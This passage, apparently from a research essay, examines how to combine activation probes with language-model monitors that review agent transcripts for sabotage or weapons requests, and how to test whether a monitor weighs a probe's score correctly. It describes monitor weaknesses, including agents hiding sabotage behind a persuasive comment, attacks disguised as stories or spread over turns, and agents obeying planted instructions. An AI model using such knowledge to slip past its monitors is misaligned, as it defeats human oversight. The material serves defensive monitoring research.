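McKenzie and colleagues ranked all conversations by probe score and sent the monitor a fixed share closest to the median, where the probe seemed least certain. They averaged the two scores for those conversations and kept the probe's score for the rest. For most monitors, this gave a higher AUROC than either the probe or the monitor alone, or matched the monitor's AUROC with a third to a half of its compute. With the probe, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well reading 40% of the conversations as it did alone reading all of them. The strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B, gained no accuracy from the probe. At the other extreme, averaging in scores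 from a prompted Gemma-3-1B made the result much worse than using the probe alone.

Looking for uncertain cases near the median score makes sense only because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If one transcript in a hundred is bad, the median transcript is almost certainly harmless. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using their selection rule in real deployments, where the probe would instead forward any conversation that looks high-stakes.

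*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks by comparing a probe's score with two thresholds. A prompt scoring below the lower threshold passes, and one scoring above the upper threshold counts as an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the prompts in between, and its verdict replaces the probe's. The table shows how the probe and Flash did separately.

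| Prompts | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
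| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

With the researchers' weights for each kind of error, the probe's overall error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash than the best cascade did increased the error again, so on some prompts it was better to keep the probe's confident verdict. However, the error bars are wide, and most of the differences between cascades fall within them. The work informed Google DeepMind's use of probes in Gemini, but these figures come from test datasets, not live traffic.

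Both cascades consult the monitor when the probe is uncertain. What matters, though, is whether the monitor would do better. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, define the value of consulting it as

value = P_monitor(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

and train a second probe to predict this value from the same activations. One of their examples is a report on a wrist scan showing cysts and a partly torn ligament, which the dataset labels low-stakes. The first probe scored it 0.05 and the monitor, Gemma-3-27B, scored it almost 1. Selection by uncertainty sent it to the monitor anyway. Averaging the scores gives 0.53, which a threshold of 0.5 would turn into a false alarm. The second probe predicted a value of −0.66, so the system kept the first probe's correct answer. In another conversation, a user asked how best to damage someone's car. There the first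 probe was confidently wrong, so selection by uncertainty never consulted the monitor, which would have been right.

When the system could consult the monitor on up to 35% of conversations, selecting them by predicted value raised the AUROC by 4.0 points over the method of McKenzie and colleagues. The second probe's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true values. They were still useful with a monitor that was worse than the probe on average, because the system could pick out the conversations where that monitor helped and consult it only on those.

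Replacing the probe's score with the monitor's verdict makes sense only when the monitor is more accurate than the probe on the selected cases, which is no longer safe to assume. On one agent's runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than Kimi K3 did from reading the text, at the same 1% false-positive rate. A cascade that discarded such a probe's score after the first stage would lose the more accurate of its two scores. Averaging the two scores halves both the benefit of a correct monitor and the damage from a wrong one.

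### Fitting a formula

An average gives both sources equal weight whether or not they deserve it. Logistic regression estimates the weights from labelled transcripts:

log-odds that the transcript is bad = a + b·m + c·s

Here m is the monitor's rating converted to log-odds, s is the probe's score, and a, b and c are the fitted numbers. The inputs don't have to be calibrated or on the same scale, because b and c correct for that. If the probe's score mostly duplicates information already in the monitor's rating, c will be close to zero, even if the probe is accurate by itself.

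Suppose a developer fits the formula to a sample in which half of the transcripts are bad and gets a = 1.6, b = 0.8 and c = 1.0, with s measured in standard deviations above the average harmless step. If only 1% of cases in deployment are bad, a must fall by log 99, or 4.6, to −3.0. The monitor gave the Cabo payment a rating of 35, so m is −0.6. Only one harmless step in a hundred reaches the payment's probe score, which puts s at about 2.3 if the scores follow a bell curve. The formula gives

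−3.0 + 0.8 × (−0.6) + 1.0 × 2.3 = −1.2

which is a probability of 23%. Now suppose the disagreement runs the other way, with a monitor rating of 90 (m = 2.2) and a probe score half a standard deviation below average. The result is −1.7, or 15%. Either case would justify a review at the earlier threshold of 5%, but neither would justify stopping the agent at 50%. If the monitor's rating were 90 and the probe's score 2.3, the probability would be 75%.

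Such a fit needs few labels when both classes are common. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), logistic regression on several detectors' scores often reached its full accuracy with 100 to 200 labelled responses, and combining detectors gave well-calibrated results. But hallucinations are much more common than sabotage. At a base rate of 1%, 200 randomly chosen transcripts would include about two bad ones. A developer would have to add known or staged cases of misbehaviour and then correct *a* as above, and the weights would be reliable only to the extent that those cases resembled real ones.

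The harmless examples should come from the transcripts the monitor will receive in deployment. If a probe first selects those transcripts, fitting the formula to the selected ones prevents the double counting described earlier. The monitor must also rate the examples with the same prompt it will use in deployment, and changing the monitor requires refitting the formula. Using a single weight c means assuming that the probe is equally informative on all transcripts, so if the probe fails on long ones, the formula needs an extra term for length.

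Setting a threshold also takes labelled examples, and a threshold that meets its target on those examples can easily miss it on new ones. Pona and colleagues wanted cascades with at least 80% accuracy. When they accepted any threshold that met this target on a few hundred labelled examples, the cascade missed it on new examples in 43.6% of 500 trials. Requiring thresholds to pass a statistical test with a safety margin cut the failure rate to 5.6%, but the cascades then consulted the monitor about twice as often, and in a third of the trials no threshold passed.

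Anthropic has built a system that uses both a cascade and a formula. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how a linear probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Exchanges above a threshold go to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is

0.55 × probe's log-odds + 0.45 × classifier's log-odds

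A separate threshold turns this score into a decision, so only the ratio of the weights matters. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%. The system used a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language-model classifier on everything. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one method that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

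This is good evidence that combining scores afterwards works at scale, but for a different task. The classifier was specially trained to detect one kind of harm, whereas a monitor of agents has to judge whether a long series of actions fits the user's request.

### Do probes and text readers make different mistakes?

Combining the two scores with a formula helps little if both sources fail on the same transcripts. In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that probes and text classifiers made uncorrelated errors, and gave this as a reason to combine them. Later tests support a weaker claim. On attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores had with each other, although all three were trained on similar data. Adding the probe to the classifier also stopped more attacks than adding a second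 classifier. They chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which inflates the results, but weighting the probe and the classifier equally worked almost as well.

A lower correlation is still not zero, and one measured on attempted attacks doesn't show whether the two raise false alarms on the same harmless text. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) cites an earlier study of truthfulness in which probes and the model's own answers rarely disagreed when both were confident, and most disagreements came from differences in confidence. The Gemini results are more encouraging because the probe was better on known jailbreaks and Flash was better on attacks spread over several turns. For agent transcripts, developers should measure the overlap rather than assume there is none.

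### Experts and formulas

Psychologists have long compared expert judgement with formulas that use the same kinds of evidence. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In many of the remaining studies the two were about equal, so the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper.

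The formula is better at combining evidence because it gives the same evidence the same weight every time, while an expert's weights vary from case to case. It can also use an expert's judgement as an input, just as combining afterwards uses the monitor's rating. The closest parallel is the radiology experiment, where combining the evidence statistically improved accuracy, but radiologists who combined it themselves did not improve on average.

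Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare. But experts who are allowed to override a formula tend to see such exceptions where there are none.

For a monitor, a broken leg would be a fact that explains away a high probe score. For example, honest confessions set off Apollo Research's deception probe. Suppose a monitor reads such a confession and rates it 1 out of 100, but the probe's score is four standard deviations above average. The example formula still gives 6%, enough to trigger a review, because it always gives the probe's score the same weight. A monitor that saw the score and knew about this fault could dismiss the score. A developer could instead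 add a term for confessions to the formula, but only after noticing the problem and collecting enough examples.

### What the monitor gains from seeing the score

Showing the monitor the score can help it recognise known faults and find steps that need a second look. If the probe scores each step, the monitor can return to the highest-scoring one, which it may have skimmed, and check it against the user's request. This isn't possible if a formula combines the two scores after the monitor has finished.

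The best support for this comes from rule-based flags rather than probe scores. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used tools to flag suspicious steps, such as an action the task did not authorise, and put each flag directly before the step in the monitor's prompt. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall rose for five of six fairly weak monitors, by up to 19 percentage points. Each flag came with a reason the monitor could check, which a bare score lacks.

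The flags helped the monitor notice attacks more than they helped it rate them. With the flags, far fewer failures came from overlooking the attack altogether. In most of the remaining failures, the monitor described the harmful action but accepted an innocent explanation, or identified the attack but rated it too low. This suggests that the monitor could be shown where a probe reacted but not how strongly, and a formula could add the strength afterwards. This arrangement has not yet been tested with probes.

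### What the monitor's judgement loses

If the monitor rates a transcript without seeing the probe's score, its rating is independent evidence. Once it has seen the score, the score influences its rating by an unknown amount. Agreement between the two is then weaker evidence that they are right, and combining them in a formula may count the probe's evidence twice. If the probe stops working after an update to the monitored model, ratings influenced by its scores may hide the failure, whereas independent ratings would start to diverge from the scores.

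If the monitor sees the score, the developer also can't read and change the weights directly, as they could with b and c in a formula. The weight a monitor gives the score can vary with the wording of the prompt and the model's version, and the monitor's written explanation is not a reliable guide to that weight.

If the monitor sees the probe's score and decides how much it counts, an agent trying to hide sabotage could neutralise both safeguards with one persuasive comment. *Back to Basics* reports failures in which monitors accepted comments that made an action look routine. If the scores are combined afterwards, such a comment might still lower the monitor's rating, but the probe's score would count in full. This protection is only partial, because the comment could also affect the activations and therefore the probe's score.

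### Which arrangement fits which conditions

The main reason to use a cascade is the volume of transcripts. If the monitor can read every transcript, filtering them first only adds chances to miss something. If it can't, the probe's threshold for passing transcripts on should be low, and the monitor should also read a small random sample of the rest, because otherwise nobody will learn what the probe misses.

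For the transcripts that the monitor reads, combining the two scores afterwards is the better default when a developer has representative labels and a fairly stable mix of tasks. This approach has the best evidence and keeps the monitor's rating independent of the detector's score. With too few labels to fit weights, an unweighted average of the two log-odds is a reasonable start if the monitor and detector are about equally accurate and their scores are on comparable scales. That average would be a poor choice with a monitor as weak as Gemma-3-1B.

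Showing the monitor the score makes most sense when the probe points to particular steps, its common faults are known and visible in the text, and the monitor is capable enough to check for them. It may also suit new deployments, because the monitor can at least read about a new kind of task that a formula fitted to earlier tasks can't account for. A developer who wants these benefits can have the monitor record a rating before it sees the score, and use that rating in the formula. The monitor can then review the transcript again with the score, looking for specific facts, such as an honest confession, that justify sending the case to a person.

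## How can one test whether a monitor weighs the score well?

The test proposed here combines parts of published experiments on radiologists, code auditors, judges and agents. Nobody seems to have run these parts together on a monitor that is shown a probe's score.

The monitor first rates each transcript without a score. It then rates the same transcript in new requests, each with a different version of the score. The researcher uses labelled transcripts to work out how far each score should have moved the rating, and compares this with how far the rating actually moved.

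### Choosing the transcripts

The harmless transcripts must resemble the bad ones, or the probe may score well by detecting something that merely accompanies misbehaviour. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent obeyed a planted instruction in 141 runs and did not obey it in 99, and another 40 runs contained no planted instruction. One probe, trained to separate the obedient runs from all the others, perfectly distinguished the 99 runs from the 40. But it separated the 141 obedient runs from the 99 with an AUROC of only 0.63. It had mostly learned to detect the planted instruction, not whether the agent obeyed it.

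Estimating the likelihood ratio on a mixture of attacked and clean runs would greatly overstate how informative such a probe is in a queue where most transcripts contain an attack. The test set therefore needs harmless runs in which the agent met the same temptation or used the same risky commands. It should also exclude the probe's training transcripts, since the probe will usually do better on those than on new ones.

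### The monitor's own reading and four versions of the score

The monitor's own reading should come from a request that doesn't mention a probe, and later requests should not include that reading. Kumaran and colleagues tested the effect of including it by giving Gemma 3 12B a second prompt in which the advice was blank. When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, its average confidence matched the ideal almost exactly. When the prompt showed it, Gemma was overconfident by 21 percentage points, although the prompt added no new information. A developer who plans to show the monitor its earlier rating in deployment should test that arrangement separately.

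The monitor then sees each transcript with four versions of the score.

| Version | What the prompt contains | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | A note that no score is available | How much ratings vary without any new evidence |
| Real | The probe's actual score | Whether the score makes the monitor more accurate |
| Altered | A higher or lower score in place of the real one | How strongly the score moves the rating |
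| Random | A randomly drawn score, described as random | Whether the monitor can ignore a number that carries no information |

The real and altered versions come with the same description of the probe's accuracy, so the monitor can't know that a score is altered and should respond as if it were real. It should ignore the random score, because the prompt discloses its source. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave the judges they tested no such warning.

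### Why weight of advice suits probes poorly

Weight of advice is the change in an estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, so the estimate and the advice have to be on the same scale. Suppose the monitor raises its rating of the Cabo payment from 35 to 40 after seeing a probe score of 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without converting the score, the weight of advice is 5/(0.4 − 35), or −0.14, which would suggest that the monitor moved away from the advice.

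Even after the score is converted to a probability, the weight of advice can't describe how the monitor should update when its own estimate matches the probe's. Suppose 10% of transcripts are bad, and the monitor's reading and the probe's score each justify a probability of 50% on their own. Each has a likelihood ratio of 9, so if they are independent, together they justify 90%. The weight of advice is undefined for this change from 50% to 90%, because it divides by the distance between the two estimates, which is zero. The monitor should be more suspicious after two independent signs of sabotage than after one, whereas two people who independently date the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869 have no reason to change the date.

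### Measuring the weight in log-odds

The researcher can instead divide how far the monitor's log-odds moved by how far the score should have moved them. Suppose the monitor's own reading is 20%, or −1.39 in log-odds, and the score has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two are independent, the score should add 2.30, which gives log-odds of 0.92, or 71%. The table compares three monitors that start from 20%.

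| Final probability | Final log-odds | Movement | Share of the due weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.62 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 71% | 0.92 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.58 | 1.56 |

The first monitor gave the score about a third of the correct weight, and the last gave it about one and a half times the correct weight.

These shares assume that the monitor kept its own reading at full weight, which a single case can't confirm. The weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists also lead from 20% to 35%, although they include a slight discount on the radiologist's own reading. To separate the two weights, the researcher needs many transcripts with different combinations of reading and score, and can then fit a regression:

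final log-odds = a + d × own log-odds + b × log(likelihood ratio of the score)

As in the radiology experiment, b is the weight on the score and d is the weight on the monitor's own reading. The constant a is a shift that doesn't depend on the score. A monitor that combines the evidence correctly has a = 0 and b = d = 1. Altered scores are useful for this fit because they provide both high and low scores for the same transcript.

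The researcher should test all three values together, since two errors can partly cancel. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports a joint test of this kind on people, which rejected correct updating in all three versions of the experiment. Participants shrank their log-odds towards even odds but also overreacted to informative signals. Measuring only the average final probability could have missed both errors.

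One cannot safely assume which way a monitor will err. Gemma overreacted to opposing advice, whereas every model tested in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) changed its probabilities too little, although larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule. An instruction to "trust the probe more" could therefore make some monitors more accurate and others less accurate.

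A single value of b can also hide a difference in how the monitor weighs high and low scores. Liu and Gao's auditors treated assurances and alarms differently, so the researcher should estimate separate weights for scores that ought to raise suspicion and scores that ought to lower it. A low score may also make the monitor read less carefully. To test this, the researcher can compare how often the monitor's written assessment mentions a known piece of evidence, such as the unfamiliar payee, with a low score and with no score.

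### Finding the proper weight when the evidence overlaps

The likelihood ratio of 10 in the example describes all transcripts. To find the ratio among transcripts that look equally suspicious to the monitor, which allows for overlap, the researcher can fit two models to labelled transcripts. One predicts whether a transcript is bad from the monitor's own reading, and the other uses the reading and the score together. Then, for each transcript,

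log(ratio allowing for overlap) = log-odds from reading and score − log-odds from reading alone

Suppose 20% of the transcripts that the monitor rates at 20% are bad, but 40% of those that also have the high score are bad. The high score then multiplies the odds by 2.7 instead of 10, from 1:4 to 2:3, so the correct final probability is 40%. A monitor that ends at 35% has given the score 78% of the correct weight, not the third calculated under independence. One that ends at 71%, which seemed correct under independence, has given the score more than twice the correct weight.

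A logistic regression will often be enough for the second model, but it may need a term that lets the score matter more for some readings than for others. Agarwal and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can pick up such patterns without the researcher specifying them. Their estimate of b was 0.26 with the ratio that ignored overlap and 0.53 with one that allowed for overlap across several abnormalities. To test whether a monitor ignores overlap, as the radiologists did, a researcher can fit the regression with each ratio and check which better predicts the monitor's final ratings.

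Asking a language model for the likelihood ratio is a poor substitute for labelled data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that models asked directly for a log likelihood ratio gave inflated weights, often with the wrong sign. Results were better when the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be if the event happened and if it didn't, and the ratio was computed by adding 0.5 to each rating and dividing the first by the second. But this method can't produce a ratio above 10.5/0.5 = 21, which is too low for a probe whose flag has a ratio of 40.

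### Correcting for calibration and noise

A monitor may weigh the evidence correctly but report its conclusions on a compressed scale. Suppose it always reports half of its log-odds. A score that should add 2.30 will add only 1.15 to the reported log-odds, and the monitor will wrongly appear to underweight the score in the regression. One can correct for this by calibrating the monitor's ratings on separate transcripts without scores, then applying the same correction to the ratings before and after the score. Kumaran and colleagues did this with 40,000 questions. Their correction divided Gemma's log-odds by 3.3, which lowers a raw confidence of 99% to 80%.

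Ratings of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to set limits. Agarwal and colleagues limited every probability to between 5% and 95%. In a test of rare misbehaviour, those limits would change ratings of 0.1% and 4% both to 5%. A floor of 0.1% would be more suitable, and the researcher should check that other floors give similar results.

Random variation in the monitor's own reading also distorts the estimated weights. If true differences between transcripts have a variance of 1 and the noise in a single rating has a variance of 0.25, the estimate of d for a perfect monitor will be 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the monitor will seem to discount its own reading even though it doesn't. Averaging five separate ratings cuts the noise variance to 0.05 and raises the estimate to about 0.95. Agarwal and colleagues could not ask a radiologist for five independent readings of one X-ray,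 so they corrected for the noise using other radiologists' readings of it.

### When the monitor, the probe or both are wrong

The test should include transcripts from all four combinations of a right or wrong monitor and a right or wrong probe.

| Monitor alone | Probe | Good use of the score | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The monitor becomes somewhat more confident | It counts shared evidence twice |
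| Right | Wrong | It usually keeps its verdict | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | It often corrects its verdict | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | It gains little confidence | It treats a shared error as confirmation |

The test needs to include both right and wrong scores, because a monitor that copied the probe would appear perfect if every score were right, as would one that ignored it completely if every score were wrong.

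Even an ideal monitor will sometimes follow a wrong score, because it doesn't know which scores are wrong. Researchers can allow for this by comparing the monitor with the fitted model on the same transcripts. Suppose the monitor's own verdict is right and the probe's score is wrong on 100 transcripts. If the model would switch to the wrong verdict on 20 of them and the monitor switches on 60, the difference is evidence of over-reliance. If both switch on 20, the monitor is using the probe about as well as the available evidence allows.

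Sorting transcripts by a single rating also makes chance changes look like effects of the score. Suppose the monitor is undecided about 100 transcripts and gets each one right half the time. It will get about 50 wrong on the first call, and about 25 of those right on a second call with the same prompt. A researcher who added the probe's score only on the second call would wrongly credit the probe with those 25 corrections.

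Liu and Gao found this effect, known as regression to the mean, when they examined how often auditors changed their first verdicts. Prompt changes unrelated to the evidence produced similar rates of change, so they dropped an explanation based on those rates. Kawada and Kellis avoided a similar effect by using half of a model's unaided answers to sort the problems and the other half to measure its performance on them. A researcher testing a monitor can likewise use some of the calls without a score to sort the transcripts, then compare the rest with the calls that include a score.

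### Does the monitor understand the scale?

A monitor may give a score too little weight because it distrusts the probe or because it misunderstands the number. To tell these apart, the researcher can present the same information in several formats. Suppose harmless steps have an average probe score of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the Cabo payment scores 0.40. One prompt gives the raw score. Another gives its percentile, with 99% of harmless steps scoring lower. A third reverses the scale, giving an "honesty score" of −0.40 and an explanation that lower values are more suspicious. All three also include how often bad and harmless steps score this high, because otherwise the percentile would contain information that the raw score lacks.

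The final ratings should be the same in all three formats. Suppose b is 0.9 with percentiles, 0.4 with raw scores and −0.3 with the reversed scale. The negative value would mean that the monitor became more suspicious when the honesty score was high, probably because it assumed that a high number from a detector is always a bad sign. The low value for raw scores might mean that the monitor treated 0.40 as a low score because the scale goes up to 1.

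In a separate request, the researcher can ask the monitor which of two scores is more suspicious. A wrong answer suggests that the problem lies in how the scale was described. If the monitor answers correctly but still shifts its ratings in the wrong direction in response to the score when it reviews transcripts, it can interpret the scale but doesn't do so reliably during a review. One of Liu and Gao's auditors had a similar gap between checking a claim and using it in an audit.

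### Does the monitor count the evidence twice?

Two pairs of prompts can test whether a monitor that reviews only flagged transcripts accounts for how those transcripts were selected. In the earlier example, 1% of all transcripts and 29% of flagged ones contain sabotage, and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 40.

Both prompts in the first pair state that 29% of the transcripts the monitor receives contain sabotage, but only one adds that a probe flagged every transcript. This should not change the monitor's ratings, because the 29% already includes the effect of the flag. Suppose it raises the rating of a typical transcript from 29% to 50%, an increase of 0.9 in log-odds. Counting the whole flag again would add 3.7, so the monitor has counted about a quarter of the flag's evidence twice.

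Both prompts in the second pair state that 1% of *all* the agent's transcripts contain sabotage and give the probe's error rates. Again, only one prompt adds that the probe flagged every transcript the monitor receives. This time that statement should raise the log-odds by 3.7. A monitor that ignores all statements about selection would pass the first comparison and fail this one.

To test for a subtler form of double counting, the researcher can give the monitor the same score under two names, such as "probe result" and "reason for review", and explain that both come from one measurement. The second mention should not change the monitor's judgment. The two mentions should be worded differently, because the models Kawada and Kellis tested were better at discounting exact repeats.

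### Does the mere presence of a number matter?

A monitor may react to the presence of a score regardless of its value, as GPT-4.1 did to earlier marks for one piece of creative writing. One can test for this by comparing the monitor's ratings of the same transcript under three prompts. The first doesn't mention a detector, the second states that a detector examined the transcript but that its score is unavailable, and the third gives a score with a likelihood ratio of 1. Such a score is equally common among bad and harmless transcripts that the monitor finds about equally suspicious, so it should not change the rating.

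The prompts should otherwise be identical. Kapetanovic and colleagues used a similar sequence, but their prompt with the earlier mark also included an attempt number. They therefore caution that they can't attribute the difference between their last two conditions to the mark alone.

The constant *a* in the regression captures any reaction to the mere presence of a score. A straight line can miss a sudden jump, so the researcher should also plot the average change in rating for each band of scores. If the monitor reacts the same way to every score above some level, the plot will show a step where the regression shows only a moderate slope.

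### What altered scores can't measure

The cleanest way to measure a score's influence is to change the score and keep the transcript fixed, but this can produce combinations of score and transcript that would never occur in deployment. Suppose the probe gives a high score to every transcript in which an agent openly admits to disabling a firewall for an attacker. If the researcher replaces one of those scores with a very low one, the monitor may rightly conclude that the probe is broken. The researcher also can't use the labelled data to work out how much weight the low score deserves, because no similar transcript in the data has such a score.

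One way to reduce this problem is to swap scores only between transcripts of similar length that the monitor rated similarly. Each altered score is then at least one that the probe gave to a similar transcript. Liu and Gao also tried to make their false alarms resemble real warnings. Where possible, they took a true warning about the vulnerable version of a function and attached it to the same kind of operation in the patched version.

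Altering the scores also breaks their link to the truth, so a monitor that uses a good probe well will become less accurate. Altered scores are therefore suitable for estimating b, but accuracy should be measured with real scores.

### Measuring the benefit

With real scores, the researcher can compare the accuracy of the monitor that sees the score with that of the monitor alone, the probe alone, and a formula that combines the monitor's own reading with the score. Beating the monitor alone shows that the score helps. Beating the probe shows that the monitor contributes something, since a monitor that only copied a better probe would also beat the monitor alone. The comparison with the formula shows how much of the available benefit the monitor obtains. Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 for the monitor alone, 0.85 for the probe, 0.88 for the formula and 0.86 for the monitor with the score. The monitor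 with the score has beaten both sources, but its gain over the probe is 0.01, only a third of the formula's 0.03.

The monitor might beat the formula, for example by recognising honest confessions that set off the probe. That would be the best evidence for showing it the score. If the formula does no better than the monitor alone, the score adds little to the monitor's own reading, and the monitor is right to change its ratings only slightly. This was nearly the case for the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Comparing the probe with a simple text classifier is a useful further check. In Sinha's study, a probe trained only on runs with a planted instruction predicted whether the agent would obey with an AUROC of 0.853, but a classifier based on word frequencies in the visible text reached 0.855.

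The researcher should report log loss as well as AUROC, because AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks transcripts. A monitor whose probabilities were far too high whenever it was given a score could still rank them perfectly. Log loss also depends on calibration. It is −log(p), where p is the probability the monitor gave to the correct label. In the worked example with independent evidence, 71% of such transcripts are bad. A monitor that reports 71% has an average loss of 0.60, compared with 0.87 for one that reports 35% and 0.73 for one that reports 90%. The researcher should also report recall at the false-positive rate the developer intends to use.

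### Sample size when bad cases are rare

When the base rate is 1%, a random sample contains very few bad transcripts, so the researcher can use 500 bad and 500 harmless ones instead. The researcher sends each transcript to the monitor in a separate request, so that the unusual mixture can't affect its judgments, and can still give the 1% base rate in the prompt. To estimate performance in deployment, the researcher gives each harmless transcript 99 times the weight of each bad one.

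With this weighting, a few harmless transcripts can greatly change the estimated precision. If the monitor flags 60% of the bad transcripts and one of the 500 harmless ones, the estimated precision in deployment is 75%. Two false alarms lower it to 60%, and three lower it to 50%. Researchers therefore need many harmless transcripts as well as enough bad ones.

Gao calculates the minimum for setting a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate will not exceed a limit α, a researcher needs at least

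n = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. The reason is that, with fewer cases, there is more than a 5% chance that all of them score below the level that the right threshold would have to reach. The minimum is 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, so Gao set none, even for a 10% limit. These minimums also say nothing about how many bad cases the threshold will catch. With 38 bad cases and a recall of 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and with 400 it is about 5.

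The case where the monitor's own reading and the probe are both wrong needs the largest sample. If each independently misses 20% of bad transcripts, both miss the same 4%, so 1,000 bad transcripts would yield only 40 examples. The researcher can deliberately include more of these examples, but must then give them less weight in any overall average.

### Repeated calls are not new cases

Calling the monitor many times on the same transcript reduces random noise but doesn't show how it would treat other transcripts. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 24,000 calls to each judge but used only 20 texts, so they calculated the uncertainty by resampling texts rather than calls. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimated drop in the mark was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.14.

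For a fixed number of calls, testing new transcripts is usually better than repeating measurements on the same ones. Suppose the effect of a score varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 1, and a single measurement has noise with the same standard deviation. Ten measurements on each of 100 transcripts give a standard error of 0.10 for the average effect, while one measurement on each of 1,000 transcripts gives 0.04.

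Different transcripts may not be independent either. SHADE-Arena has 14 scenarios, so hundreds of runs and thousands of steps cover only 14 kinds of task. The researcher should resample whole scenarios and keep each one entirely in either the training data or the test data. When Sinha kept all runs of the same user task on one side of the split, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.795 and the text classifier's from 0.855 to 0.780.

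Some calls will produce no usable rating. More than a quarter of the sets of three matching calls to Llama-3.2-3B had at least one missing answer. If a provider blocks more requests when the prompt includes a high score, and the researcher counts every block as a rating of 100, the monitor will appear to defer to the probe. Researchers should decide how to treat missing answers before running the test and report how many there were for each version of the score.

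### Separate development and test sets

A researcher who tries ten prompts and reports the best one will usually overstate how well it works. On Liu and Gao's first set of functions, the best way of presenting the notes raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 percentage points, but the gain did not recur on new functions. They then compared further methods on a development set of 237 pairs of functions, chose one, wrote down their predictions and tested that method once on 300 unseen pairs.

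A test of a monitor needs three sets of transcripts, with no scenario in more than one set. The researcher uses the first set to calibrate the monitor's ratings and estimate the likelihood ratios, and the second to choose the prompt and the format of the score. The researcher should fix the prompt, the formula, the threshold and the main comparison before opening the third set. If the monitor, the probe or the monitored model changes, the weights and likelihood ratios may no longer hold, and the researcher will need fresh transcripts to measure them again.

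## How should the score be shown, and the monitor calibrated?

If a monitor misuses a probe's score, its developer can change what the prompt states about the score, when the monitor sees it, or how a program turns the monitor's rating into a probability. Nobody seems to have compared these changes on a monitor with a probe score. The closest evidence comes from Liu and Gao, who tried eight ways of presenting notes to code auditors, and from Yang and colleagues, who tried prompts, labels, training and steering on agents with unreliable tools. In both studies, a promising remedy often did little on new data or another model.

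### Which number to show

A monitor given only a raw score or a percentile can't work out both how often bad transcripts score that high and how often harmless ones do. A calibrated probability reflects both rates, but it also includes the base rate of sabotage, so a monitor that combines it with its own estimate of how rare sabotage is will count the base rate twice.

Another option is to show counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies. In the breast cancer example from von Felten and colleagues, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive, or about 7%, have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so a reader who compares 8 with 99 can't forget to account for it.

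People solve Bayesian reasoning problems much more often when the numbers are given as counts instead of probabilities. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students improved from 7% to 45% with counts. The gain was still about 30 percentage points on problems with two or three pieces of evidence, which are more like combining a reading of the transcript with a detector score.

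Most people still fail to solve Bayesian problems when the numbers are given as counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder. Fenwick and colleagues point out that training also improves performance with probabilities.

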